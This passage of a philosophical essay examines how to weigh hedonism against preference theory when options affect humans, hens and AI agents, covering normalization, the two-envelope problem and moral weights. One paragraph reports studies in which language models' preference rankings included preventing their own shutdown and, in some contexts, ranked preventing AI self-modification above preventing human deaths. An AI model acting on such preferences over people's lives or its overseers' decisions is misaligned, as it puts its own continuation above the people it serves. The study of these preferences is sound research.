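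Nora might reasonably be undecided about whether the agents' goals count. Suppose she splits her credence of 0.6 in preference theory evenly between a version on which they do and a version on which they don't. Each version has its own spread, so under range normalization her own preferences have a rate of 0.25 on one version and 1 on the other. The average is 0.625, just below her break-even rate, so she should go to the beach.

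Now suppose that she accepts Mogensen's account and thinks there is an even chance that the agents have unconscious emotions. Her doubt is then about a fact, and the project has an expected score of 20 on a single preference theory, so the range is 20 and the rate is 0.5. The rate therefore depends on whether she is unsure about the agents' minds or about the nature of welfare, even though she gives the same chance in each case that the project does them any good. This is awkward for anyone persuaded by MacAskill and colleagues' case of the woman who refuses to eat chicken, which suggested that she should not have to find out what kind of doubt she has before deciding.

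### How many digital minds, and how much could they gain?

The size of M matters as much as whether the agents' goals count. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe several ways in which minds running on computers could gain far more than humans from the same resources. People can copy software quickly wherever there is hardware to run it, so digital minds could soon outnumber humans. They could also need less energy. In one example, the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. And since computer hardware is much faster than neurons, a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

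Digital minds might also have more intense pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary reason to think that human pleasure falls short of what is possible. An animal can lose all its chances to reproduce by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal or mating can gain it nearly as much. Natural selection therefore favored intense pain more strongly than intense pleasure. Engineers would not face this constraint, and might design minds whose pleasures are as intense as the pain of the worst torture.

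A digital mind might have preferences that are easy to satisfy, such as wanting only that there be at least fourteen stars, or that somebody press a certain red button. These two preferences would affect the rate differently. There will be more than fourteen stars whatever we do, so the preference about stars creates no gap between options, unless one option is to create the minds that have it. The preference about the button creates a gap whenever someone can choose whether to press it.

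The more minds an option affects, the wider the range of whatever kind of good they have. If we add to Nora's four options the earlier one that benefits a million agents by one preference unit each, range normalization gives a rate of 0.00001, and each doubling of the number of agents halves it. If the option also gives each agent one hedonic unit of pleasure, both ranges are a million and the rate is 1. If the agents have pleasures but no preferences that count, the rate is 100,000. So even if we knew how many digital minds there will be, we could not tell whether they would raise or lower the rate without knowing what kinds of good they have.

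*Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI systems* discusses an interview in which Shulman expects vast numbers of AIs with desires. The post suggests that it may become clear that AI systems have preferences that matter well before it is clear whether they are conscious. Hedonic scores are especially hard to estimate because we have no reason to think that any state of an AI system is the same type of state as pleasure or pain in a biological organism. We therefore have nothing to compare with a human's best and worst experiences. Other theories of welfare don't face this particular obstacle.

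This creates a risk of bias. If we add AI agents to the option set as soon as we can estimate their preferences, we will tend to enter 0 for their pleasure when we should enter "unknown". The rate will then fall because we know more about their preferences than about their pleasure.

### Do AI models have stable preferences?

Scoring an agent under preference theory also assumes that it has preferences stable enough to measure. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 20 language models in *AI Revealed Preferences*. Earlier studies had mostly asked models what they would prefer, but this study made each model choose between two tasks and then start on the one it chose.

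In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. In another experiment, they chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all of them preferred questions designed to prompt the kind of writing they produced when told to write whatever they liked, mostly contemplative essays. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome.

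Wang and colleagues also checked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Cycles were rarer in more capable models. For the questions, the correlation between capability and the chance of a cycle was −0.67. Some of this trend may arise because several models tended to pick whichever option came first, or whichever came second. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models that did this most, the correlation for the questions was −0.60, and a set of occupational tasks no longer showed a clear trend.

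Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found much less stability when they varied the setting. They gave five models pairs of outcomes to choose between, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The 50 outcomes included saving lives in different regions, saving animals, receiving money and preventing the AI's own shutdown. Overall rankings were very similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. But about 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and the relative values changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio between their values was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school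 essay, but it did so for none of the regions when it had no context.

The two studies are compatible, because Wang and colleagues looked mainly at which tasks models prefer, and Trhlik and colleagues also found that the broad order of preferences holds up. But normalization depends on the sizes of the gaps between options, which varied most. If the agents' project scored 40 in one setting and 2.47 times as much in another, the rate would be 0.25 or 0.10 with range normalization, and 0.32 or 0.12 with variance normalization.

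A further difficulty is that a model's choices between gambles yield an interval scale only if they are consistent in the way expected-utility theory requires. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) concludes that language models observably fall short of this, but still finds the theory useful for describing how they behave. Newer models may do better if the trend that Wang and colleagues found continues.

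Even if a model's choices were perfectly consistent, they would not be enough to settle the agents' score. These experiments measure dispositions to choose, and Wang and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences or moral status. On Mogensen's account, we would also need evidence of affect, and on Smithies's, evidence of feeling. As with Ann's and Ben's holidays, we cannot tell from choices alone whether finishing a project matters more to an agent than finishing the family history matters to Nora.

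### Normalizing individuals instead of theories

Preference theory needs a way to compare individuals before it can score an option that affects both Nora and an AI agent. One way is to normalize each individual's preferences by range (as the zero-one rule does) or by variance.

Normalizing each individual's values limits how much any one being can count. Shulman and Bostrom note that such methods mostly rule out beings whose claims are enormous because their preferences are extremely strong. They also object that a digital thermostat might get the same weight as a person. But the methods don't limit the effect of numbers. In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, St. Jules points out that if we normalized each individual's values by their own range or variance, other animals could outweigh humans because there are so many of them. Suppose a donor could move one person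 halfway up their scale, or 100 hens a tenth of the way up theirs. The total gain would be 0.5 for the person and 10 for the hens.

AI agents make this problem worse, because people can copy them at will. If every copy has its own scale from 0 to 1, anyone who runs a thousand copies of an agent multiplies the weight of its goals by a thousand. If we normalize theories instead, a theory's total influence stays the same however many beings it counts. A million agents cannot make preference theory dominate hedonism, because their preferences also add to the spread we divide by.

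The two kinds of normalization can also work together, so that human preferences lose influence in two ways. Suppose we use the zero-one rule to compare individuals within preference theory, and then normalize the theories by range. An option that takes a million agents from their worst outcome to their best scores a million on preference theory, while Nora can gain at most 1 from satisfying her preferences, so the agents outnumber her within that theory. Equalizing the theories' ranges then makes her greatest possible gain in preferences worth 0.00001 hedonic units, less than the smallest difference in how much she would enjoy the beach.

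## What does calibrating on humans alone involve?

Nora's exchange rate changed because the spread came to include options that help hens or AI agents. She could prevent this by measuring the spread over human options only and applying that rate to every being. Many people who compare humans with other animals also set the scale using human cases, usually to avoid a puzzle about averaging that arises even if nobody measures a spread.

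### Two elephants and one human

Brian Tomasik sets out the puzzle in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. Two elephants and one human are about to suffer the same temporary pain. One button will spare the human, another will spare both elephants, and we can press only one. We give a 50 percent chance to the view that every individual counts equally, and a 50 percent chance to the view that individuals count in proportion to their neurons. To keep the numbers simple, Tomasik supposes that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. (This rests on an outdated estimate. Elephants actually have about 257 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as humans, though 98 percent of them are in the cerebellum.)

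Suppose we count sparing the human as 1. Sparing the two elephants is then worth 2 if individuals count equally and 1/2 if neurons count, which averages 1.25, so we should spare the elephants. But we could instead count sparing the elephants as 1. Sparing the human is then worth 1/2 or 2, respectively, which also averages 1.25, so we should spare the human.

| What we fix at 1 | Value of the other, if individuals count equally | Value of the other, if neurons count | Average |
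|---|---|---|---|
| The human | 2 | 1/2 | 1.25 |
| The two elephants | 1/2 | 2 | 1.25 |

The choice of unit changes how much is at stake under each view. With the human fixed at 1, all three individuals together are worth 3 if they count equally and 1.5 if they are weighted by neuron count, so the equal-counting view has more influence on the average. With the two elephants together fixed at 1, the totals are 1.5 and 3, so the neuron view has more influence.

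Tomasik also applies the zero-one rule to this case. The worst outcome is that all three suffer, and the best is that none does. If individuals count equally, sparing the elephants is two thirds of the way from worst to best, and sparing the human is one third. If neurons count, the fractions are reversed, so both buttons have an expected score of 1/2. Variance normalization gives the same tie if the options are to spare nobody, the human, the elephants or everyone. A tie seems sensible for such a symmetrical case, but Tomasik doesn't recommend the rule in general. Suppose someone is unsure whether only her own welfare matters or the welfare of all animals on Earth does. The rule would probably favor selfishness, because raising her own welfare by a given fraction of its range is much easier than raising that of all animals by the same fraction.

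Holden Karnofsky described a version of the puzzle in 2018 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which had to divide its money between people and farm animals. On an "animal-inclusive" view, a chicken counts for at least 1 percent as much as a human, and on a "human-centric" view it counts for nothing. Karnofsky's method A measures everything in human lives improved. Even a 10 percent credence in the animal-inclusive view gives a chicken at least 0.1 percent of a human's weight. A great deal of money would then probably go to chickens, since Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns could spare over 200 hens from cages for each dollar. Method B measures everything in chicken lives improved. A human is worth at most 100 chickens on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centric view, so a 10 percent credence in the human-centric view has almost the same effect as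 certainty.

Karnofsky found method A more intuitive, because it implies that there is more value at stake in the world if animals count, but saw no clear principle for choosing it. In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, St. Jules points out a further problem with method B. If there is any chance that chickens are worth nothing, the expected value of a human measured in chickens is infinite or undefined.

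### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about values

According to Tomasik, the puzzle has a solution when our uncertainty is about facts. Suppose we are certain that what matters is pleasure, and that pleasure is the rate at which neurons fire in certain parts of the brain. We have measured this rate in humans and call the result 1. We have not yet measured it in elephants, but we think two elephants are equally likely to have a total of 1/2 or 2. If we switch from helping the human to helping the elephants, we are equally likely to lose 1/2 or gain 1, for an expected gain of 0.25. Switching back would either double 1/2 or halve 2, for an expected loss of 0.25, so we should help the elephants. Fixing the elephants' value at 1 would be a mistake here, because it would treat 1/2 and 2 as the same amount of pleasure.

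Tomasik thinks there is no such solution when the uncertainty is about values. If one theory counts individuals equally and another counts neurons, each has its own arbitrary unit, like Tom's two theories about the letters. If we multiply the neuron theory's values by 1,000, the average is 500.5 for the human and 251 for the elephants. Tomasik therefore warns against averaging moral weights. Suppose someone gives equal credence to valuing a chicken at two thirds of a human and at one tenth. They should not conclude that a chicken is worth 0.38 of a human, unless their uncertainty is about what chickens feel.

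Fixing the human's value is therefore easiest to defend if our doubts about animals are mostly doubts about facts.

### Two procedures that share a name

"Calibrating on humans" can refer to a statistical procedure or to a reference-point procedure.

In the statistical procedure, we normalize hedonism and preference theory over human options and keep the resulting rate for other beings. At Nora's original rate of 1 and a credence of 0.6 in preference theory, the AI agents' project is still worth 24 hedonic units, the hens' treatment is worth 16, and she should still write the family history.

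In the reference-point procedure, we choose some human experience, such as a migraine, and hold its value fixed whatever turns out to be true about animals. Suppose the migraine counts as 10, and we think there is a 50% chance that a hen's broken wing hurts her as much as a migraine hurts a person and a 50% chance that it hurts her a tenth as much. The broken wing then counts as 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5.

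Only the statistical procedure is normalization. The reference-point procedure doesn't use a spread, so adding options cannot change its results. It compares a hen's pain with a person's pain, but doesn't determine how many hedonic units equal one preference unit. Normalizing the theories doesn't change the comparison between the hen and the person. A donor choosing between a hen and an affectless agent needs to know both how much the hen feels and how that compares with the agent's satisfied goals.

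### Pinning the scale to human experience

*The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (Shiller 2024) defends the reference-point procedure as the research organization Rethink Priorities used it. The organization's Moral Weight Project ran from 2021 to 2023 and estimated how animals' capacities for welfare differ, so that donors could compare the impact of helping animals with that of helping people (Bob Fischer, *New Open Access Book*). A being's welfare range is the gap between the best and the worst welfare it can have at a time. The researchers could not observe this in animals, so they relied on proxies such as brain size and aversive behaviour. Different theories about the proxies gave different estimates.

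To combine the estimates, the researchers gave humans a value of 1 and non-existence a value of 0 under every theory. Two shared points are enough to convert one scale into another, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The theories can then differ only in the values they give to animals.

Shiller uses two charities to show why it matters which value the disagreement is about. Suppose an oracle will tell us, with equal probability, that a donation to a tuberculosis charity does ten times as much good as the same donation to a charity that removes lead, or half as much. If we know how much good the tuberculosis charity does and call that 1, the lead charity is worth 0.1 or 2, an average of 1.05. If we instead know how much good the lead charity does and call that 1, the tuberculosis charity is worth 10 or 0.5, an average of 5.25. So we cannot tell from the ratios which charity to support unless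 we also know which charity's value we would revise.

Shiller argues that in the case of animals we would revise their value and not our own, because we know our own pleasure and pain by introspection. A pricked finger hurts as much as it does whatever the relation between neurons and suffering turns out to be. If you have a migraine and somebody tells you the true ratio between human and chicken suffering, your head will not feel better or worse. This is why, for the two elephants, Shiller accepts the calculation in human units and rejects the one in elephant units. (An alien who reasoned this way would fix its own value, which critics count as an objection.)

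Shiller states two assumptions. The first is that we have introspective access to how much we can suffer, which is hard to explain and open to doubt. The second is that only felt experience matters. The project assumed hedonism throughout, so its theories disagreed about the evidence for feelings but not about what makes a life go well. Humans had the same value on every theory only for that reason, and Shiller does not claim that they have the same value on every moral theory.

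Shiller also would not simply extend the project's method to non-biological systems. Similar behaviour is good evidence of similar feelings in animals that share our ancestry and much of our neuroanatomy, but a language model shares neither. Even among animals, play may be better evidence about the welfare of chickens than about that of fruit flies.

The defence also works only if there is a fact about how much an animal suffers. Shiller reports that Tomasik and Carl Shulman doubt this, because they think calling a state "suffering" is partly a value judgement, which the physical facts may not settle. If they are right, some doubts about animals are doubts about values after all. Shiller finds their view more plausible for insects than for chickens, which probably share the kind of state that underlies our consciousness.

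Comparing hedonism with preference theory would require a further step. Shiller thinks this step is sometimes possible, when two theories value something for exactly the same reasons. For example, "hedonism+" agrees with hedonism about pleasure and pain but also values autonomy. We can treat a migraine as equally bad on both theories, then use hedonism+'s trade-offs to work out how much autonomy is worth in units of pain. This doesn't work for hedonism and preference theory, because they count a migraine as bad for different reasons.

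### More than one human reference point

St. Jules also thinks that we should fix the value of human experience and that most uncertainty about animals is then factual. If we learned that humans have 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion, we would not conclude that our suffering matters less than we thought. Discovering that an animal suffers as we do is like discovering that ice is water. We would learn that there is more water in the world, but the value of the water we already knew about would not change.

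But St. Jules notes that human experience contains more than one candidate for the fixed point. Besides pleasure and pain, people have belief-like preferences, which are judgements that something would be better or worse, such as Nora's judgement that it is better to know the truth about her marriage. Suppose a certain pain is equally likely to matter twice as much or half as much as a certain belief-like preference. If we fix the value of the pain, the preference is worth 1.25 times as much as the pain on average. If we fix the value of the preference, the pain is worth 1.25 times as much as the preference on average, so the elephant puzzle also arises within a single person.

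Even two pains can be hard to compare. St. Jules is unsure how bad some past pains were relative to others, and doubts there is always a precise answer. Tomasik gives a similar example about Jim, who has a happy childhood and then dies of cancer at 23. On one theory, his life contains ten times as much happiness as suffering, and on another it contains ten times as much suffering as happiness. If we fix his happiness at 10, his suffering is −1 on the first theory and −100 on the second, and with equal credence in each, his life has an expected value of −40.5. If we instead fix his suffering at −1, his happiness is 10 or 0.1, and the expected value is 4.05. So agreeing to use human units isn't enough to tell us whether Jim's life was good on balance.

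Someone might try to connect the two reference points by asking how much suffering people would accept to satisfy a preference. If Nora would endure three migraines to finish the family history, we could say that finishing it is worth three migraines. A post that followed in October 2024, *Animals matter a lot on non-hedonic views*, argues against using suffering as the common unit. There are many kinds of suffering, and choosing any one of them looks arbitrary. People also differ in how easily they can disregard pain. If Tom would endure only one migraine for his book, Nora may want her book more, or she may simply mind migraines less. On this method, the most fanatical people would have the strongest preferences, because they would suffer almost anything for their cause. The method also gives no answer for an affectless agent, since it has no suffering to trade.

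St. Jules proposes using each reference point separately. We would value everything once relative to a particular pain and once relative to a particular belief-like preference. We would then decide by a method that doesn't require converting between the two, such as a moral parliament. This is an imaginary assembly in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Tomasik favours the same approach for chickens. Instead of averaging the weights of two thirds and one tenth, he imagines a faction for each weight, and the two factions divide his charitable resources between them.

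Bargaining can produce sensible decisions without an exchange rate, because each delegate compares only gains on their own theory. Suppose Tom has equal credence in hedonism and preference theory and faces two decisions. In the first, he can gain 10 hedonic units or 2 preference units. In the second, he can gain 1 hedonic unit or 9 preference units. Tossing a coin for each decision would give an expected gain of 5.5 units on each theory. The delegates would do better to trade, because if preference theory's delegates concede the first decision and hedonism's concede the second, Tom gains 10 hedonic units and 9 preference units.

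Karnofsky suggests a similar bargain between views about animals. Suppose that work for hens improves 1,000 chicken-years of life per dollar, that the best ordinary charities for people improve one human year for every $500, and that a chicken-year is worth 0.5 percent of a human year. Each dollar spent on hens is then worth 5 human years, 2,500 times as much as a dollar spent on those charities. Now suppose a rare opportunity arises to improve 2 million human years for $1 million, or 2 years per dollar. This is 1,000 times better than the usual opportunities for people, but less than half as good as helping hens, so maximizing the average would mean passing it up. Karnofsky finds it intuitive that we should take an opportunity that is outstanding on one plausible view if the sacrifice on another is modest, and here the sacrifice on the animal-inclusive view is only $1 million of the money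 for hens.

A moral parliament has gaps too, because the outcome depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree and on which decisions they can trade. If Tom's only decision is what to do with the letters, there may be nothing to trade. A parliament also doesn't establish how many hedonic units equal one preference unit, since it reaches decisions without an exchange rate.

Some conclusions about animals hold on every human reference point, so the delegates don't need to bargain over them. St. Jules considers any reason that applies to humans, such as the badness of their pain or the importance of their preferences. Suppose that, for every level of strength, a chicken is at least half as likely as a human to have a reason of the same kind that is at least a hundredth as strong. The chicken's expected weight is then at least 0.5 × 1/100, or 0.5 percent of a human's, on every reference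 point. The argument works for chickens because they probably have both feelings and preferences. It would fail for an agent known to have no feelings, whose weight would be 0 relative to a human pain but could be large relative to a human preference.

### How much could goods other than pleasure add?

The Moral Weight Project assumed hedonism. In Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates*, Fischer argues that assuming another theory would probably change the project's estimates by less than a factor of 10. He compares hedonism with an objective list theory on which pleasure counts alongside friendship, knowledge, meaningful work and other goods.

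Fischer's argument is about Tortured Tim, who is in extreme physical pain but has friends, love, knowledge and practical skills. It seems very implausible that these goods make his life good on balance while the torture lasts. If they did, living an extra day under torture would be in his interest, even if that day brought no further benefits.

To see how Fischer gets from this judgement to a number, suppose that the worst pain scores −100 and the greatest pleasure 100, so that the hedonic range is 200. The argument then has three steps:

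1. Tim's other goods cannot lift him above 0, so together they are worth less than 100. Adding them to the best hedonic state gives a range of less than 300, which is 1.5 times the hedonic range.
2. The torture may have removed some goods, such as the ability to run his own life. If it removed half of them, the ones he still has are worth less than 100 and the full set less than 200. The range is then less than 400, or twice the hedonic range.
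3. There may also be non-hedonic evils, such as being violated. If they are as bad as the goods are good, the range runs at most from −300 to 300, which is three times the hedonic range.

Fischer thinks these figures are probably too generous, since Tim's life seems very bad rather than just below neutral, but he allows for a factor of 10 to be cautious. If a chicken's hedonic range is a tenth of a human's and the chicken has none of the other goods, a factor of 3 would reduce its welfare range from 0.1 to about 0.03 of a human's.

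The argument assumes that pleasure can be as good as pain can be bad. Shulman and Bostrom's evolutionary argument gives a reason to doubt this, but the assumption matters little. If the greatest pleasure scored only 10, the same three steps would give factors of about 1.9, 2.8 and 4.6. The last factor cannot exceed 5, however small the greatest pleasure is.

The judgement about Tim is more open to challenge. People who refuse Nozick's experience machine may think that a few ordinary goods are worth more than any amount of pleasure. Suppose Sarah can enter the machine and have 100 units of pleasure, or stay outside with 10 units of pleasure and a tenth of the other goods available to people. If she should stay outside, that tenth must be worth more than 90, so all the other goods together must be worth more than 900. With evils to match, the range would be over ten times the hedonic range.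 But Tim would then be well above neutral with only half of these goods, so anyone who adds goods together cannot hold both that Sarah should stay outside and that Tim is not above neutral. Fischer replies that Sarah's life doesn't seem bad on balance even if she enters the machine, so losing the other goods does not push her below neutral, just as having them does not lift Tim above it.

Even if Fischer is right about objective lists, the result does not give an exchange rate between hedonism and preference theory. Pain is on the objective list, and Fischer assumes that it is as bad on the list theory as on hedonism, which gives those two theories a common unit. Range normalization would remove this agreement about pain. If hedonism has a range of 200 and the list theory a range of 600, equalizing the ranges makes a migraine count for a third as much on the list theory as on hedonism.

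Preference theory does not list pain as a component of welfare, so it does not offer a common unit in the same way. The judgement about Tim does not carry over to it either. Suppose Tim is a martyr who wants, more than anything, not to betray his friends. Preference theory may imply that his life is going well while he holds out, whereas hedonism implies that it is going terribly. Fischer's estimate also concerns welfare at a particular time, but many important preferences are about a life as a whole. For example, we cannot score Nora's preference to spend her marriage knowing the truth by looking at a single moment of it.

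### Which human options?

Anyone using the statistical procedure also has to decide which human options to count. The table gives the range-based rate for four human-only option sets, with illustrative scores.

| Human options | Hedonism's range | Preference theory's range | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's four options for the summer | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| The same four, and a summer with an untreated kidney stone | 210 | 50 | 4.2 |
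| The lives still open to Nora | 40 | 80 | 0.5 |
| A newborn's day | 30 | 3 | 10 |

In the second row, the kidney stone scores −200 on hedonism and −40 on preference theory. Including it raises the rate to 4.2, slightly above the 4 we got by adding the hens. If Nora's credence in preference theory is 0.4, either addition moves her from the beach to the family history. Variance normalization accounts for how rare such pain is, but it doesn't remove the effect. If the kidney stone has a probability of 1 percent, the rate is about 3.4. At one in a thousand, it is about 1.7, which is still enough to change her choice.

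The third row covers whole lives. People adapt to many changes in their circumstances, so the lives open to Nora may differ little in total pleasure. But they may differ greatly in whether she raises a family or does work she is proud of, and she may care about those things very much. At a rate of 0.5 and a credence of 0.6 in preference theory, she should go to the beach, which is also what she should do when we add the AI agents.

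Even without preferences about whole lives, the length of time we calibrate over matters. The worst second a person can have is worse than an average second of the worst possible day, because the most extreme pain rarely lasts. Suppose that, on hedonism, welfare per second is −100 in the worst second and 20 in the best, but averages −40 over the worst day and 10 over the best. Hedonism's range per second is then 120 for single seconds and 50 for days. Unless preference theory's range shrinks in the same proportion, the exchange rate between the theories changes.

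The upper end of the human range is also unclear. Tomasik asks whether a person's best possible welfare is the best her present brain allows, or the best she could have if her brain were rewired so that she never got used to pleasure. If rewiring counts, hedonism's range could be enormous.

Using many people instead of one would make the set less dependent on Nora's tastes, but we would then have to compare people's welfare. *Welfare comparisons within and across species* explains why this is difficult even within one species. If Ann cries out at an injection and Ben does not, Ann may be suffering more, or she may express the same suffering more strongly. We can't determine which from measurements alone, so we have to assume that individuals are similar in some respect.

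Newborns, in the last row, can feel pain and comfort but have few preferences beyond wanting the present feeling to stop or continue. On a version of preference theory that counts only preferences about life as a whole, they have none that count, so a set containing only their options gives no rate. Newborns have little effect on an average over everyone if each year of life has the same weight. If the first two years of an 80-year life are like the newborn's day and the rest are like Nora's summer, the average ranges are 10.5 and about 9.8, and the rate is about 1.07.

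But the newborn, like the sick hens, has a lot at stake under hedonism and little under preference theory. Anyone who leaves out hens because they have few preferences should therefore leave out newborns too. Including newborns because they are human requires a reason why being human should matter to an exchange rate between pleasure and preference.

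## Does the sensitivity defeat calibrating on humans alone?

Whichever human options we choose, the rate they give can change once we add options that affect other beings. Someone who wants to apply a human rate to hens and AI agents therefore has to answer this argument:

1. The human rate is the ratio of the two theories' spreads over human options.
2. That ratio changes when we add options that affect animals or AI agents.
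3. Nothing makes the human options the right set for measuring spread.
4. So the human rate has no authority over choices that affect other beings.

The first premise just describes the statistical procedure. The second holds for Nora's list, where the range-based rate fell from 1 to 0.25 when we added the AI agents' project and rose to 4 when we added the sick hens. A fixed prior would keep the rate constant, but Nora's four options would then be a poor sample of what the prior covers, which raises much the same worry. The argument therefore depends mainly on the third premise.

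As it stands, the argument would also count against every option set, because the rate from a wider set would change too when we add still more options. To defeat human calibration in particular, a critic has to show that some wider set is better.

### Matching theories on too few cases

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives an example that seems to support the critic. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by people's average welfare, and total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum. Matching the theories in a world with only one person may seem natural because the average and the sum are the same there, but total utilitarianism would then settle nearly every choice about population in a world of billions, even for someone who thinks it is probably false.

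Suppose eight billion people each have a welfare of 10, and we could quadruple the population while halving average welfare. The total would rise from 80 billion to 160 billion, and the average would fall from 10 to 5. If we match the theories on one-person worlds, we should go ahead if our credence in total utilitarianism is above about one in 16 billion.

Matching the theories on an enormous population has the opposite effect. In a world of 10^100 people, raising everyone's welfare by 1 adds 10^100 to the total and 1 to the average. If we treat those gains as equal, the 80 billion units at stake for total utilitarianism equal less than 10^-88 of a unit on the average scale, and average utilitarianism determines the choice. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call both ways of matching partisan.

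Calibrating on humans could be partisan in the same way. With the AI agents' project on Nora's list, preference theory has a range of 40 and hedonism a range of 10. If she keeps the human rate of 1, preference theory at 20 percent credence has the same weighted range as hedonism at 80 percent. The project then beats the walking trip, her best option on both theories, whenever her credence in preference theory is above 25 percent. If the project instead gave a million agents one preference unit each, a credence of about 0.001 percent would be enough.

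But the example also counts against calibrating on the wider set. When the list includes the option that helps a million agents, the range-based rate is 0.00001, so Nora should choose the family history over the beach only if her credence in preference theory is above 99.999 percent. Hedonism then dominates her ordinary choices, as average utilitarianism dominated choices about billions of people when we matched the theories on 10^100.

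The choices someone faces determine which option set resembles the one-person world. Nearly all of Nora's choices are about people, so a set full of AI agents is as unrepresentative for her as a world of 10^100 people is for us. But for someone who decides how to run a million agents, the human set is unrepresentative.

### What each aim requires

We might normalize theories to state how they really compare, to give them fair influence, or to get a workable scale. The third premise has different consequences for each aim.

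Suppose Nora wants the true comparison. If a preference unit is worth one hedonic unit, it cannot become worth a quarter of one because somebody listed another project. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues agree that, for this aim, the normalization should stay the same across all decisions. So neither the human rate nor the rate from any other list is a special guide to the true one. If Nora has another reason to think the true rate is 1, such as a firm view about how pleasure and preference trade off, a change in the ratio of spreads gives her no reason to doubt it.

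If Nora wants each theory to have fair influence, the critic is right about choices that affect other beings, because preference theory gets far more than its share when she applies the human rate to the agents' project. She could use a rate of 1 for choices that affect only people and 0.25 for choices that also affect agents, but this can make her choices cyclical. Suppose the agents also have a smaller project worth 25 preference units, and her credence in preference theory is 0.6. At a rate of 1, she chooses the family history over the beach, by 7.6 to 6.4. At a rate of 0.25, she chooses the beach over the smaller project, by 4.6 to 3.75, and the smaller project over the family history, by 3.75 to 3.1.

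A single rate has to be a compromise between the kinds of choice she faces. If 1 percent of her decisions are about affectless agents, the variance-based rate is 0.90 when we average over option sets, so the human rate of 1 is a reasonable approximation. If 20 percent are, the variance-based rate is 0.39 and the approximation is poor. Calibrating on humans alone is therefore roughly fair for someone whose decisions are nearly all about people, as long as the few others do not have enormous stakes.

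A scale can work as a convention without a privileged set. Someone like Beth, who thinks there is no true rate to find, can use any fixed set, and a fixed human set keeps her choices from being cyclic. Even if the third premise is true, then, the conclusion does not follow.

This works only if Beth wants nothing from the scale except consistency. MacAskill and colleagues still object to matching average and total utilitarianism on one-person worlds when they assume that the two theories cannot be compared. They want a scale that is neutral between theories even if there is no fact about which has more at stake. Anyone who shares that aim has the same problem with the human set as someone who wants fair influence.

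If the rate is purely conventional and a donor supports AI agents over hens only because it is 1.2 instead of 1.1, other people have no reason to adopt that ranking, since they could have chosen a different rate.

### Do humans know the scale better?

A defender of human calibration can argue that people know both kinds of good from their own experience. Nora has felt pain and has had her wishes frustrated. Shiller gives two reasons why this matters when we choose a unit of suffering. People can notice which parts of an experience hold their attention and move them to act, whereas learning this about another animal would take a great deal of neuroscience. They can also recall or imagine the experience and weigh it against other things they care about. We could define a unit by an injury to a fish, but we would have little idea how much that unit mattered.

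We know our own experience imperfectly. A commenter on *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* points out that people judge intense pain mostly from memory, which may understate it, and that they sometimes tell themselves they are fine when they are suffering. We also don't know whether our own experiences are more or less intense than other people's. If each of us holds our own experience fixed and averages over the possibilities, we may all conclude that other people's experiences matter more. St. Jules mostly accepts these points but still thinks measuring everything relative to human experience is defensible.

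Setting an exchange rate between theories raises a more basic difficulty. Nora's good knowledge of human pleasures and preferences helps her score human options accurately, but it does not show that she should measure spread over only those options. Similarly, a pollster who knows one town well can report its opinions accurately and still be wrong about the country.

The defender also argues that the wider set depends on guesses. With an option that helps a million agents on Nora's list, the range-based rate varied from 0.00001 to 100,000, depending on whether the agents had preferences, pleasures or both. The rates from the four human sets in the previous section also varied widely, but only from 0.5 to 10.

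The critic can reply that leaving the agents out is also a guess, because it treats their number as zero. This is a good reply if the aim is fair influence over every choice that anyone might face. But the critic needed a better set than the human one, and the wider set is no better as a practical source of a rate until somebody can say what it contains.

### Would an alien reach the opposite answer?

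The symmetry objection is against treating our own experience as a special reference point. It resembles an older puzzle about money, in which one of two envelopes contains twice as much as the other and you hold one of them. If you call the amount in your envelope 1, the other contains 2 or 1/2, for an average of 1.25, so it seems you should switch. But the same reasoning would apply if you held the other envelope.

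In the comments on Shiller's post, Lukas Finnveden imagines someone who has lost all memory of pleasure and pain. She can help a human or an alien, and she thinks the alien's welfare is equally likely to be worth half as much as the human's, the same, or twice as much. Knowing nothing about either kind of experience, she has no reason to prefer one, so she would accept a penny to help the human. Then her memory returns. If she now fixes the value of human experience at 1, the alien's is worth about 1.17 on average, so she would pay two pennies to help the alien instead. She ends up a penny poorer, which she could have predicted from the start.

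Another commenter, titotal, describes an accident in space in which a human and an alien, from about equally advanced civilizations, can together save only one of their two friends. The human friend is slightly closer. Suppose that only neuron counts matter, and that the human gives the alien a 50 percent chance of having as many neurons as a human, a 25 percent chance of having a tenth as many and a 25 percent chance of having ten times as many. On average, the alien has 3.025 times as many neurons, so the human tries to save the alien's friend. The alien reasons the same way and tries to save the human's. According to titotal, both should see that their positions are symmetrical and save whoever is closer.

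Shiller replies that the human and the alien have different evidence, because each knows only their own experience. Their disagreement is odd but not necessarily irrational. To show that the loss of a penny is avoidable, Shiller asks what the person without memories should have believed at the start. Suppose she thought that one kind of experience was worth 1 and the other 2, but didn't know which was which. If she then learns that human experience is worth 2, the alien's must be worth 1, so she has no reason to switch.

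If the alien is equally likely to be worth double or half the human's value, whatever she learns that value to be, then the alien's possible values must extend higher than the human's. In that case she should have favoured the alien from the start and refused the first penny. Her only alternative is to spread her beliefs over infinitely many values, each with probability zero, but such beliefs lead to predictable losses for other reasons.

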